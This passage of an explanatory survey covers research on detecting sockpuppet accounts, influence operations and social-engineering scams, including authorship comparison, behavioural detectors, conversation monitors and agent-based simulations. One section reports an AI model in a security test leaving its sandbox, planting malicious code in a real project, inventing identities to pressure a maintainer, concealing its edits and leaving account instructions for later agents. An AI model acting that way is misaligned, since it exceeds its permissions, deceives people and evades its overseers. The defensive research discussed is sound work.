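Whichever measure the investigator chooses, each text becomes a list of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are. Suppose account A uses "the", "but" and "I" 6, 1 and 2 times per hundred words, account B uses them 5, 1 and 2 times, and account C uses them 3, 0 and 6 times. The similarity is 0.998 between A and B and 0.70 between A and C, so a threshold of 0.9 would link A only to B. Real comparisons use hundreds of measures, and the scores for pairs with the same operator overlap a great deal with the scores for pairs with different operators.

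Some of that overlap comes from subject matter. Two strangers who argue about the same election will both type "ballot", so their posts share character sequences even though different people wrote them. Some developers counter this by training an embedding on pairs of texts that share an author but not a topic.

Rivera Soto and colleagues tested how well 40 models could tell whether two texts belong together, for instance because they share an author. On fixed lists of pairs, which can control for topic, the best style embedding averaged an AUC of 0.73 in ranking matching pairs above unmatched ones. Character and word sequences reached 0.64 and function words 0.61. A leading embedding for comparing meaning reached 0.53, barely better than guessing.

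A small test compared methods for finding an author's other texts among many candidates. A style embedding ranked the right author first 83% of the time. The language model GPT-5.2 did so 59% of the time and used more than 750 times as much computation. Newer LLMs may have narrowed the accuracy gap.

*Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) found that comparing bundles of posts made it much easier to tell whether two Reddit accounts had the same author. But many sockpuppets never write enough to fill a bundle. *Detecting Sockpuppets in Deceptive Opinion Spam* (2017) notes that writers of fake reviews use an account only a few times, often once. The investigator also has no complete list of possible authors, so must always be able to conclude that none of the known candidates wrote the posts.

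### How false matches multiply

An AUC of 0.73 would be a problem even when comparing a single pair of accounts, and searching a whole community means comparing many more. A community of *n* accounts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 accounts form 49,995,000 pairs. A detector that wrongly matches 0.1% of unrelated pairs would then produce about 50,000 false links.

Suppose the community contains 100 real sockpuppet pairs and the detector finds 70 of them. Its precision then depends almost entirely on the false match rate:

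| False match rate | False links | Real links found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 70 | 0.14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 70 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 70 | 58% |

False links do more damage if the investigator treats linked accounts as one group. With 50,000 false links among 10,000 accounts, the average account has ten. If these links were distributed at random, they would connect nearly all the accounts into one group with a single supposed operator.

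Starting from a known sockpuppet makes the task much easier. The detector then makes only 9,999 comparisons, and the same 0.1% error rate produces about ten false matches, few enough for a person to check.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that narrows the search automatically. An LLM first summarises each account's posts, noting clues such as occupation, interests, accidental disclosures and writing habits. An embedding search picks the most similar candidates, and an LLM then reasons about which of them, if any, belongs to the same person. The system uses a confidence score to decide whether to name a match or abstain.

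When the researchers linked Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, the full system found 45.1% of the matches at 99% precision. Without the reasoning step, it found 4.4%. In a harder test, which involved matching people's activity in different film communities on Reddit, it found only 2.8% at the same precision.

These tests mostly assumed that every account had a match among the candidates. In a real search most accounts would have none, so more of the proposed matches would be wrong. The Hacker News users had also linked to their LinkedIn profiles before the researchers removed the links, so they probably took little care to hide. Sockpuppet operators can invent a different job and home town for each account, which would remove or falsify many of the clues. The method may therefore work better on honest people with a private second account than on sockpuppet operators.

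### Sockpuppets in comment sections

*An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017), one of the largest early studies, analysed 62.7 million posts from nine communities, including the comment sections of CNN, Breitbart and NPR. The company that hosted the discussions supplied anonymised IP addresses, which identify internet connections. The researchers first discarded the most heavily used addresses to avoid linking strangers on a shared connection. They then labelled two accounts as sockpuppets if, in at least three discussions, both had posted from the same address within 15 minutes of each other. They identified 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups, most of them pairs.

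Some of these accounts were not deceptive. Kumar and colleagues counted anyone's second account as a sockpuppet. The display names differed substantially in 947 groups but were nearly identical in 403, where other users could easily guess the connection. In discussions, 60% of the accounts were neutral towards their partner, 30% gave support and 10% disagreed, so a detector that looked only for mutual praise would miss most of these pairs. Some of the dissenters made arguments that were easy to refute, perhaps to discredit the opposing side.

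The two accounts in a sockpuppet pair wrote more like each other than like comparable ordinary users. This supports the idea behind authorship comparison, but writing was not the strongest signal. A random forest classifying accounts one at a time had an AUC of only 0.68. When the task was to pick a known sockpuppet's partner from two accounts, the AUC was 0.91, and activity features alone gave 0.86.

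The pair result is partly circular because the activity features included how often two accounts commented in the same threads, which closely resembles the rule used to define sockpuppet pairs. Choosing between two accounts is also far easier than finding a sockpuppet's partner among the 846,436 users in the CNN data.

### Confirmed cases on Wikipedia

Wikipedia offers better labels because its administrators investigate suspected sockpuppets and publish the outcome. *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013) turned these cases into a collection of short texts by people trying to hide the connection between their accounts. Such texts are rare in authorship research.

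Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, assembled a much larger collection of 23,610 investigations. Their detector uses the title of the edited article and the editor's short description of the change. For each case, they train it on the group's most active account and test whether it can recognise edits by the others. The comparison edits come from other people working on the same articles in the same period. Earlier studies had mixed edits from all of a group's accounts in the training data, which therefore already included examples of any attempts to write differently on the secondary accounts.

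A single account provides few examples, so Raszewski and De Kock use meta-learning, which prepares a model to adapt quickly to new cases. The program copies a shared model, trains the copy briefly on one past investigation, and moves the shared model's weights a fifth of the way towards the copy's. After it repeats this over thousands of investigations, the shared model becomes the starting point for each new case.

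| Starting point for a new case | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on earlier cases | 0.68 | 60% | 70% |
| One model trained on all earlier cases merged | 0.63 | 51% | 75% |
| Meta-learning | 0.79 | 69% | 71% |

Merging the cases made the results worse overall, probably because knowing how sockpuppets write in general does little to help recognise a particular person. Meta-learning achieved an F1 of 0.67, lower than the 0.73 and 0.82 in two earlier studies, but those studies had an easier set-up.

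The 69% precision comes from data in which sockpuppets made about a third of the edits. Together with the recall, it implies that the detector wrongly flags roughly one ordinary edit in six. If sockpuppets made only 2% of the edits, precision would fall to about 8%. Combining the scores of many edits by one account should reduce the errors, unless an innocent editor writes like the suspect.

About a quarter of the edits had no message. In one case the sockpuppets usually left the message blank, and the AUC was 0.54. In another they wrote only the name of the section they had edited, as many Wikipedians do, and the AUC was 0.61. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that the detector can't replace human investigators. They also warn that it could expose editors who keep a separate account for their safety when working on politically dangerous subjects.

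### Recognising an operation by its behaviour

An account with little distinctive text still has to choose what to do. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) describes these choices as a policy, meaning the probability that an account takes each action in each situation. The Reddit version has 12 situations, such as having just received a reply that disagrees, and six actions: starting a thread, commenting on a thread's opening post, waiting for a reply, and answering another comment in agreement, disagreement or neither.

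The simplest way to estimate a policy is to count how often the account takes each action in each situation. If an account received 20 disagreeing replies, and started a new thread after 12 of them, waited after six and argued back after two, its estimated probabilities for those actions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Repeating this for all 12 situations gives 72 numbers, which a random forest can use as features. The researchers also tried generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a simulated user to copy the account's behaviour until a second program can no longer distinguish the two. This helps to estimate probabilities for situations the account rarely met.

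They tested the method on 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. In each of 25 rounds, they matched these with 99 ordinary accounts that had histories of similar length. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for the Russian accounts and for the ordinary ones.

| Evidence | First three actions | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, by counting | 91.4% | 93.9% |
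| Policy, by GAIL | 88.9% | 94.9% |
| Text embedding | 74.2% | 91.2% |

The advantage over text is large at the start and small by the end. The Russian accounts often opened with several threads in quick succession, whereas newcomers usually begin by replying to other people. Half of the Russian accounts did little except start threads, and another 31 mostly commented on opening posts.

With such a crude difference, a detector may not need information about the situation. Schneider and colleagues also tried BLOC, which writes an account's actions and pauses as a string. After ten actions, counting the symbols in that string gave 89.8%, against 90.2% for GAIL. Digital DNA, which compares long shared sequences, scored only 62.4% because ten actions are too few for it.

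At ten actions, GAIL missed 11% of the Russian accounts and wrongly flagged 211 of 2,475 ordinary cases, or 8.5%. The full collection contained 11,965 ordinary accounts. At those error rates, screening the full collection would flag about 88 Russian accounts and 1,020 ordinary ones, a precision of 8%.

The detector consistently missed three accounts that mostly replied to others. Their posts showed no clear sign of propaganda, so Reddit may have mislabelled them, or their operators may have used them as cover. In a simulated takeover, where the first half of an account's history came from an ordinary user, the policy and text methods both scored about 86%.

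All 99 accounts came from one organisation, and the random forest was trained on some of them and tested on the rest. The results therefore show that this organisation's accounts had recognisable habits on Reddit between 2015 and 2018. They don't establish that the same habits would reveal another operation, or that the same person ran any two of the accounts.

### When an LLM writes for every persona

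An operator who lets an LLM write the posts no longer leaves personal habits in the text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that paraphrasing with an LLM can substantially weaken authorship verification. Rewriters designed to hide authorship weaken it further. On bundles of 16 Reddit texts, the rewriting system in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* cut the AUC of a stylometric test to 0.72, compared with 0.84 and 0.90 for two other rewriters. It was designed to protect privacy, but a sockpuppet operator could use it too.

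LLMs can also create false matches. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes how ChatGPT and Gemini each have a recognisable default style. Posts that two strangers polish with the same chatbot may therefore resemble each other more than they resemble either person's unaided writing. If an operator gives the chatbot different instructions for each persona, the styles diverge and the link between the accounts becomes harder to find.

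The operator might give the model a stranger's posts to imitate, so that a detector would link the sockpuppet to an innocent person. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) tests such imitation with one writing sample per author. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* reviews evidence suggesting that models have struggled to reproduce the subtler habits of everyday writers from short prompts, though newer models may do better.

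Unusual consistency can be a sign that an LLM runs a persona. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that LLM-run personas kept almost the same opinions and rhetoric in every conversation, whereas a person might soften, joke or lose interest. It proposes asking a suspicious account the same question in several ways to see whether its position ever shifts. Committed human campaigners may also hold the same position throughout. Even a correct result would indicate only that an LLM writes the posts, not which accounts belong together.

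### An operator that is not human

In July 2026 an AI model created sockpuppets without being asked to. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), was testing whether models could break into a simulated computer network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside the simulation and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name.

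The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The testers had created unusual conditions by allowing internet access and switching off the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs, and only some of these involved false identities. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in later simulations of the incident, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were not real people.

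These sockpuppets were discovered because AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, not because anyone compared the accounts' writing. Authorship comparison might have been difficult anyway, because one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts and later agents found and used them, so an account could have several operators in turn. If those operators all ran the same model, their posts might still match, but so might posts by unrelated people using that model.

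## Detecting social engineering in profiles and conversations

A fake recruiter who targets one person at a time may leave no other accounts to compare and no group to detect. The remaining evidence is the recruiter's profile, the conversation, and the eventual request.

### From choosing a target to the request

These attacks tend to follow a regular sequence, partly because attackers often work from a script. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking survivors. The compounds practise romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks of text messages and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust, and senior staff then took over to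 extract the money.

The false recruiters in the Five Eyes bulletin take a similar course, but they want information.

| Stage | What the false recruiter does | What a detector could observe | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Looks for people with useful access | Searches and profile views that focus on certain employers | Platform |
| First contact | Sends a connection request and mentions a job | Profile details, similar messages to many strangers, ignored requests | Platform, and the target in part |
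| Trust-building | Holds an interview, praises the target, pays for a harmless report | Order of topics, questions that slowly become more sensitive | Platform, and both users' devices |
| Changing channel | Suggests an encrypted app | The suggestion, then silence on the platform | Platform, and both users' devices |
| Request | Asks for confidential information, documents or a fee | The request, a deadline, a payment | Users' devices, and sometimes a bank |

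The evidence gets stronger as the attack proceeds, but less of it is visible to the platform. The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they moved promising targets to encrypted apps early on, on the pretext of privacy.

### Fake and impersonating profiles

A platform can check a profile before anyone has replied, and without reading private messages. Copied photographs are the easiest sign to search for. A program reduces each picture to a short fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or slightly crops the image, then looks for close matches on other accounts. If "Dana Reed, recruiter" uses the same photo as an estate agent whose account is eight years older, the photo is probably stolen. If the name and employer match too, the newer account may be impersonating the older one, although some people open a second account. If the face is AI-generated, there is no original photo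 for the search to find.

The work history on a profile can also contradict itself. A recruiter may claim to have joined a firm before it existed, or to have held full-time jobs in two countries at once. Typing errors and unusual careers can produce the same contradictions, so it is safer to look for outside confirmation, such as an address on the employer's email domain or an entry in its staff directory.

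Whether a contact pattern is suspicious depends on the kind of account. *Friend or Faux* judged new Facebook accounts by whom they approached and how those people responded, but an honest recruiter also writes to many strangers and gets few answers, so it makes more sense to compare a suspicious recruiter with other recruiters. Most recruiters look for a skill, so their targets work for many employers. A recruiter whose targets share little except access to the same defence programme is more unusual.

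Organised scammers can pass many of these checks. Gressel and colleagues report that operators set up profiles with identities bought for $70 to $100 each. A valid identity document therefore doesn't establish that its owner is the person typing. Brief face-swapped video calls had become routine by the time of the later interviews. One survivor had posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry because most men would not ask for details.

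### Single messages and whole conversations

Suppose Dana writes to Tom, an engineer at a defence supplier. She says she liked his conference talk and asks whether he ever does consulting. He says he sometimes does, so she offers him $400 for two pages on the drone market, using only public sources. He sends them, and she pays the next morning, before he has signed anything. A week later she complains that the site keeps hiding her messages and asks whether he uses Signal. On Signal, she writes, "The client loved it. Which bidder does your team favour? Just your impression, but I need it tonight."

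A detector that reads one message at a time could reasonably pass nearly all of this. Even the last question might come from a colleague, but here it is suspicious because a stranger asks it after a payment and a change of channel.

A simple calculation shows how weak signs add up. For each sign, let the likelihood ratio be how many times as common it is in false recruitment as in honest recruitment. If the signs are independent, then:

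final odds = starting odds × product of the likelihood ratios

In an invented example, the likelihood ratios are 4 for the paid trial report, 5 for payment without a contract, 3 for the change of app, 12 for the question about the employer's plans and 2 for the deadline. If one recruiter in 1,000 is fake, the strongest sign alone raises the probability from 0.1% to 1.2%. All five together multiply the odds by 1,440 and raise the probability to 59%. Real signs overlap (a market-research firm may innocently show several of them), so multiplying their ratios would exaggerate the danger. A conversation detector has to learn which combinations and orders of signs matter.

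Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial content filters on 250 generated week-long dialogues that covered the friendly stage of a romance-baiting scam, before any request for money. They counted a dialogue as flagged if any single message triggered the filter. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0%, Google's Perspective 1.6% and OpenAI's moderation service 18.8%. The researchers read the flagged messages and found that all were false positives, such as a harmless joke classed as harassment. Llama Guard had flagged 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which contain open threats. OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abusive content, so their failure is weak evidence about message detectors designed for fraud, although those would also have had little to detect in these messages.

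Clumsy language is becoming a less useful clue to social engineering. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT daily, for instance to polish drafts and translate. In a trial, 22 volunteers chatted for a week with one human and one LLM, believing both were people. At the end, 46% installed a harmless app when the LLM asked them to, and 18% did so when the human asked. The volunteers had agreed to chat every day and risked no money, so these figures don't estimate how many people would fall for a scam.

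A text filter would also miss details sent inside images. In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) had an LLM pose as a customer of suspected video-chat scammers on Telegram. Of the 62 payment details the LLM collected, 41.9% were inside images.

Rereading the whole conversation after every message takes a lot of computation, so some systems keep a running summary instead. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a system that first summarises a chat after three messages. The summary records who the sender claims to be, who the sender appears to be, and how serious the threat looks. The system updates it every five messages if nothing seems wrong and every two if the threat is high. A separate component checks links, phone numbers and email addresses against the organisation the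 sender claims to represent.

The system detected all 83 scams in a collection of romance fraud, which shows high recall but does not measure false alarms. It also reached 97.8% accuracy on a new benchmark covering eight types of scam. However, a summary may omit a detail that seemed trivial in the first week but matters later.

### SE-VSim and SE-OmniGuard

Researchers rarely obtain complete conversations with fake recruiters. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) simulates them instead. In its system, SE-VSim, one language model plays a recruiter, a funding agency or a journalist and is instructed to extract personal details, financial information or intellectual property. A second model plays the target, with a personality based on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness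 and neuroticism). Each conversation ends after ten turns.

For benign conversations, the researchers kept the role and removed the instruction to extract anything. They generated 900 malicious and 450 benign conversations in total. Two people and an LLM then rated how far each attack succeeded. A partly successful attack might win the target's trust without yet obtaining anything sensitive.

Highly agreeable and highly conscientious simulated targets were especially vulnerable. Kumarage and colleagues note that this matches earlier psychological research and take the match as a sign of realism. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model playing the target was probably trained on text about that research and could reproduce the textbook pattern without behaving like a real victim.

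The researchers used these conversations to test SE-OmniGuard, a detector in which small "worker" models assess separate questions, such as whether the other party is exploiting the user's personality, which persuasion tactics appear, and what information the parties have shared. A larger model then uses their findings to classify the conversation as an attack or not.

| Detector | Accuracy, recruiters | Accuracy, all roles | F1, all roles |
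|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-series model, no examples | 0.600 | 0.578 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4o-series model, two examples | 0.720 | 0.668 | 0.517 |
| ConvoSentinel (earlier multi-step detector) | 0.690 | 0.680 | 0.640 |
| SE-OmniGuard | 0.865 | 0.813 | 0.815 |

The published scores are consistent with a test set in which half of the conversations were malicious. If that was the split, SE-OmniGuard caught about 84% of the false recruiters and wrongly flagged about 11% of the honest ones. The GPT-4o-series model given two examples raised about as many false alarms but caught only about 55% of the false recruiters. If one in 1,000 recruiters were false in real use, SE-OmniGuard's error rates would still produce about 130 false alarms for every attacker caught.

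Failed attacks were comparatively easy to detect because the attacker kept repeating blunt requests. Existing detectors had more trouble with partly successful attacks, in which the target was growing to trust the attacker but had revealed little. A warning could do the most good in these conversations, and SE-OmniGuard handled them better than the GPT-4o-series model.

It is unclear how much the personality information helped, since SE-OmniGuard differs from its competitors in several ways. The researchers also gave it each target's traits in advance. A real service would have to infer them from users' behaviour, and a list of who is trusting or anxious would be useful to any attacker who stole it.

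### Warnings during the conversation

A correct verdict on a finished conversation may come too late. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), a study from August 2026, tested whether LLMs would intervene before the harmful request. Its main test used 300 prepared conversations about renting a home, built from 20 settings. Each setting had an honest version and four fraudulent ones:

- The contact is not who they claim to be or has no authority to act.
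- The contact is genuine but has no control over this particular home.
- The evidence does not support the next step, such as paying a fee.
- Everything is genuine except the channel for the payment or documents.

Each version came in three wordings, from openly pushy to reassuring. At up to five points, the model saw only the conversation so far and had to choose whether to continue, verify, warn or stop, and name what was wrong. Any choice except "continue" counted as an intervention. Xu and colleagues then ran a smaller test with 80 fraudulent and 20 honest job-search conversations.

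| Model | Housing: intervened before the request | Housing: false alarms | Jobs: intervened before the request | Jobs: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 87.5% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 31.7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 1.7% | 47.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% | 93.8% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% | 96.2% | 85% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in recruiter scams as reliably as in housing scams, but it also intervened in 17 of the 20 honest recruiter conversations, compared with 1.7% of the honest housing conversations. That difference is far too large to attribute to the small sample. The housing results alone would make the model look almost ready to use. Some of the false alarms may have done little harm, because "verify" can mean just advising the user to confirm the vacancy with the employer. But users who get that advice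 about nearly every recruiter will probably stop reading it.

Repeated checking explains part of the problem. When Claude judged each finished job conversation once, it raised a false alarm in only one of the 20 honest cases, but it also intervened in fewer scams, just over three quarters. Each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm. With an independent 10% risk at each of five checks, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A system could wait for two suspicious checks in a row before warning the user, but some warnings would then come after the request.

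The models also intervened for the wrong reasons. In the job test, none of the five ever identified the problem when the contact was genuine but had no control over the vacancy, although Claude intervened in 90% of those cases. A mistaken diagnosis can lead to harmful advice. If the assistant tells Tom to check Dana's identity and she really does work where she claims, the check will reassure him.

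The study did not measure whether detection prevented disclosure. No user saw the warnings or had the chance to heed them, and the scammer's messages were fixed in advance, so the scammer could not try to persuade a target to ignore them. None of the models endorsed a harmful request, but this is a weak test, since Qwen2.5-7B passed it while letting all 240 housing scams continue without comment. Newer models may do better on all of these measures.

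*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing prevention by trying out warnings on 98 people. Participants listened to a scripted phone call from a supposed prosecutor and rated their suspicion as it went on. One group received no warning, one received a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and one received an LLM's prediction of the caller's next move at every stage. When the caller asked for financial information, average suspicion was 5.23 with no warning, 6.00 with the single warning and 6.27 with the LLM's predictions.

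Most of that gain came from having any warning, and step-by-step help added little. The researchers had also told all participants that the caller might be a scammer, and the participants had nothing to lose. Higher suspicion should make people less likely to disclose information, but the experiment did not test that.

### Evidence from real scams

Victims' reports are the largest source of field data. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) started with 177,989 reports to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation, and used LLMs to reconstruct 11,573 conversations, including romance, investment and job scams. It then tested whether a model could tell from the conversation so far when the scammer was about to ask for money or information.

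BERT, a 2018 language model trained on part of the data, did best, with an AUC of 0.83. Counting the turns alone gave 0.78. Four general-purpose LLMs without such training did worse than counting, scoring between 0.63 and 0.70. With the false positive rate set at 10%, BERT's first alarm came an average of 1.5 turns before the final stage, which leaves little time to intervene.

These scores measure how well a model predicts when a scammer will make the request, not whether a conversation is a scam. The data contain no honest conversations, so a "false positive" is an alarm raised too early in a real scam. The turns also come from victims' recollections, which probably leave out much of the small talk. *Victim as a Service* (2025) warns that research based on victims' accounts suffers from selection and reporting bias.

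A bank can investigate a scam from the customer's account, without access to the original chat. In *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026) trained a model, EARS, on 102,054 reports and then on conversations between bank staff and customers whose payments had looked suspicious. EARS classifies the scam as the customer explains what happened. It identified the correct tactic, out of six broad categories, in 84.41% of 1,115 real conversations. This is some of the best field evidence available, but these conversations happen only after a payment has triggered an alarm, when in many cases the money may already be gone. A false recruiter who pays the target and asks only for information might never trigger an alarm.

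The same reports suggest earlier warning signs. About three quarters of the incidents involved at least two psychological techniques, such as authority combined with urgency, and each additional technique was associated with a 26% higher expected loss. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that, among people who had encountered job scams, time pressure was most clearly associated with paying. It proposes randomised trials of cooling-off periods and similar delays. Such delays could protect people even when the detector can't tell which recruiter is fake.

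### Private messages and detection on the device

With end-to-end encryption, only the participants' devices can decrypt the messages. Where the platform does have access, scanning every chat to find a few scams means processing many honest conversations about health, money and relationships. Even if one participant has agreed to scanning, the detector also processes messages from the other, who may not have agreed.

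One approach is to let the user decide. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) presents a chatbot for the messaging app LINE that identifies the stage of a suspected romance scam, explains it and gives advice. A tool that users must consult does little for those who suspect nothing, and skilled scammers try to avoid raising suspicion.

Another option is to run the detector on the user's own device, where it can continuously check decrypted messages without sending them anywhere. The device's limited computing power and memory restrict the size of the model. Adnan and colleagues chose models that an organisation can host itself, but their main text model has 671 billion parameters. At four bits each, these would take up about 335 gigabytes, far more than a phone can hold. Kim and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 10.8 billion parameters (about 5.4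 gigabytes at four bits each), to recognise scammers posing as prosecutors. It reached 98% accuracy, compared with 90% for GPT-4o without that training. The test was narrow, however, because the honest conversations all involved a police officer issuing a legitimate summons. A model for detecting fake recruiters would need equally specific examples, which are hard to get.

If a device can't do all the analysis itself, it can limit what it shares. *One Size Fits All?* (Wang and Cheung, 2025) proposes removing personal details from phone transcripts before an outside LLM checks them, with each user choosing how much to remove. This works better for some scams than others. Deleting Tom's employer and the name of the project would protect his privacy, but it would also remove the information that shows why Dana's question is dangerous.

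*AI-in-the-Loop* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses federated learning, in which each device improves the model on its own chats and shares only its changes. The system also replies to scammers to keep them talking. Looser settings allowed longer exchanges and better detection but increased the risk to privacy.

On-device detection is still surveillance if the program reports what it finds to the platform or the police. A program that only warns its user intrudes far less, and after a false alarm an honest recruiter faces a few awkward questions instead of losing an account. But the warning protects only the person who receives it. Unless that person reports the profile, its operator can use it to approach the next target.

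## Simulating campaigns with agent-based models

To test a detector, researchers need to know which accounts belong to a campaign, but almost nobody outside the platforms has a complete list. Simulation solves this problem because researchers create the campaign themselves. An agent-based model is a simulation in which many programmed actors, called agents, each follow their own rules while the researcher observes the overall pattern.

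Researchers use agent-based models to produce labelled test data, show what traces a tactic would leave, and compare countermeasures before a platform tries them on its users. Onuchowska and Berndt (2019), in *Using Agent-Based Modelling to Address Malicious Behavior on Social Media*, built a simulation platform for comparing countermeasures. The models do not normally flag real accounts. Mulahuwaish and colleagues include them among methods for detecting attacks, but the "detection" step in their outline consists of running scenarios and estimating the impact of future attacks. Simulated scam conversations, such as those in *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026), provide similar test data for social engineering.

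### One simulation cycle

A simple model of an influence campaign works as follows:

1. Create a network of accounts and decide who follows whom.
2. Give the accounts rules. Ordinary users might post twice a day and share one post in twenty, while attackers post about one subject and follow as many people as they can.
3. Show each user some posts from the accounts they follow.
4. Update the opinions of the users who saw them.
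5. Run a detector on everyone's recent behaviour and suspend the accounts it flags.
6. Return to step 3 with the remaining accounts.

A common rule for step 4 is:

new opinion = (1 − *a*) × old opinion + *a* × content seen

Opinions and content both run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and *a* determines how far a single post moves a user. If *a* is 0.1 and a user with an opinion of 0.2 sees a bot's post at 0.8, the user's new opinion is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

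Each further post closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the user reaches 0.36 after three posts and 0.59 after ten. A detector that suspends the bot after three posts instead of ten therefore prevents more than half of the shift. The modeller can weigh this benefit against the number of legitimate accounts that the faster detector suspends by mistake. But the benefit depends heavily on *a*. If *a* is 0.01, ten posts move the user only to 0.26, and the faster detector may do more harm than good.

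### From fixed rules to language models

*Agent Based Simulation of Bot Disinformation Maneuvers in Twitter* (Beskow and Carley, 2019) uses agents that follow fixed rules to study how bots affect belief in disinformation. The agents can tweet, retweet, follow and like, which most earlier models did not allow. The paper examines "backing", in which bots follow and retweet an influencer to amplify the message, and "bridging", in which they link two communities to introduce one community's ideas to the other. In the simulation, both tactics could increase belief in disinformation. They should leave different traces, since backing produces many retweets of the same person and bridging produces unusual links between groups. Mulahuwaish and colleagues list the lack of validation as the model's weakness. Beliefs are the hardest part to check, because a platform's data record what people share but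 not what they believe.

*Information Pollution by Social Bots* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) presents another rule-based model, in which users have limited attention and prefer high-quality posts. In this model, penetrating a critical share of the network matters more for bots than posting attention-grabbing content.

Agents with fixed rules usually pass on numbers or labels, which gives a text detector no text to analyze, but agents run by LLMs write posts. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) added such agents to a year of recorded discussion from six news forums on Reddit. GPT-4o mini ran 1,000 bots alongside the accounts of 1,907 real people. The bots had to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and US politics, and discussed other news as cover. To make the bots' activity realistic, the researchers measured six properties of real users,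 such as posting frequency and the ratio of posts to comments, and had the LLM generate similar values.

The result was BotSim-24, the labelled data set used to test several of the detectors described earlier. Qiao and colleagues also tested older detectors on it. A random forest using profile data reached an F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.85 on TwiBot-20. The F1 of a RoBERTa-based method fell from 0.87 to 0.31, while BotRGCN's stayed at 0.87.

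*BotVerse* (Allegrini, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2026) simulates 500 agents, 350 that are sceptical of disinformation and 150 that spread it. The agents read live posts from the social network Bluesky but interact only with each other, so no real person sees the disinformation. The system uses digital DNA in reverse, generating behaviour from action sequences such as "post, wait, reply". Malicious agents invent a story about a trending subject, amplify it with likes and reposts, and argue with sceptics. The paper demonstrates the software but reports no quantitative comparison with real behaviour.

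The largest of these simulations is described by Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*. Its main experiments have 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 accounts run by the campaign, and a separate test had ten times as many of each. A hidden manager gives the campaign accounts instructions through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. When a civilian encounters a post, an LLM judges its relevance, direction and persuasiveness, and how confident it is in that reading. The program then changes the civilian's opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10, by:

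persuasiveness × trust in the source × user weight × repetition weight × topic rate × direction × confidence

For example, suppose the post has a persuasiveness of 0.5, trust is 0.4, confidence is 0.8, the topic rate is 0.5 and the other factors are 1. The user's opinion then rises by 0.08. Unlike the averaging rule, this formula does not reduce the step as the opinion approaches the post's position, so the two rules could give quite different results for a long campaign.

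Olejnik and colleagues ran each simulation with and without the campaign and repeated each pair 13 times. The campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 and support for eating insects by 0.132. In a separate design, it lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three effects were statistically significant, but this mainly shows that the program works as intended, because the update rule moves opinions towards whatever the LLM rates as persuasive. The researchers did not compare the opinion changes with those of real people, and they say that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

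Civilians' own posts mentioned Russia about three times as often as eating insects, even though opinions on the two topics shifted by almost the same amount. If real campaigns behave similarly, counting how often people repeat a theme will be a poor measure of how much the campaign changed their opinions.

### Adaptive bots among real people

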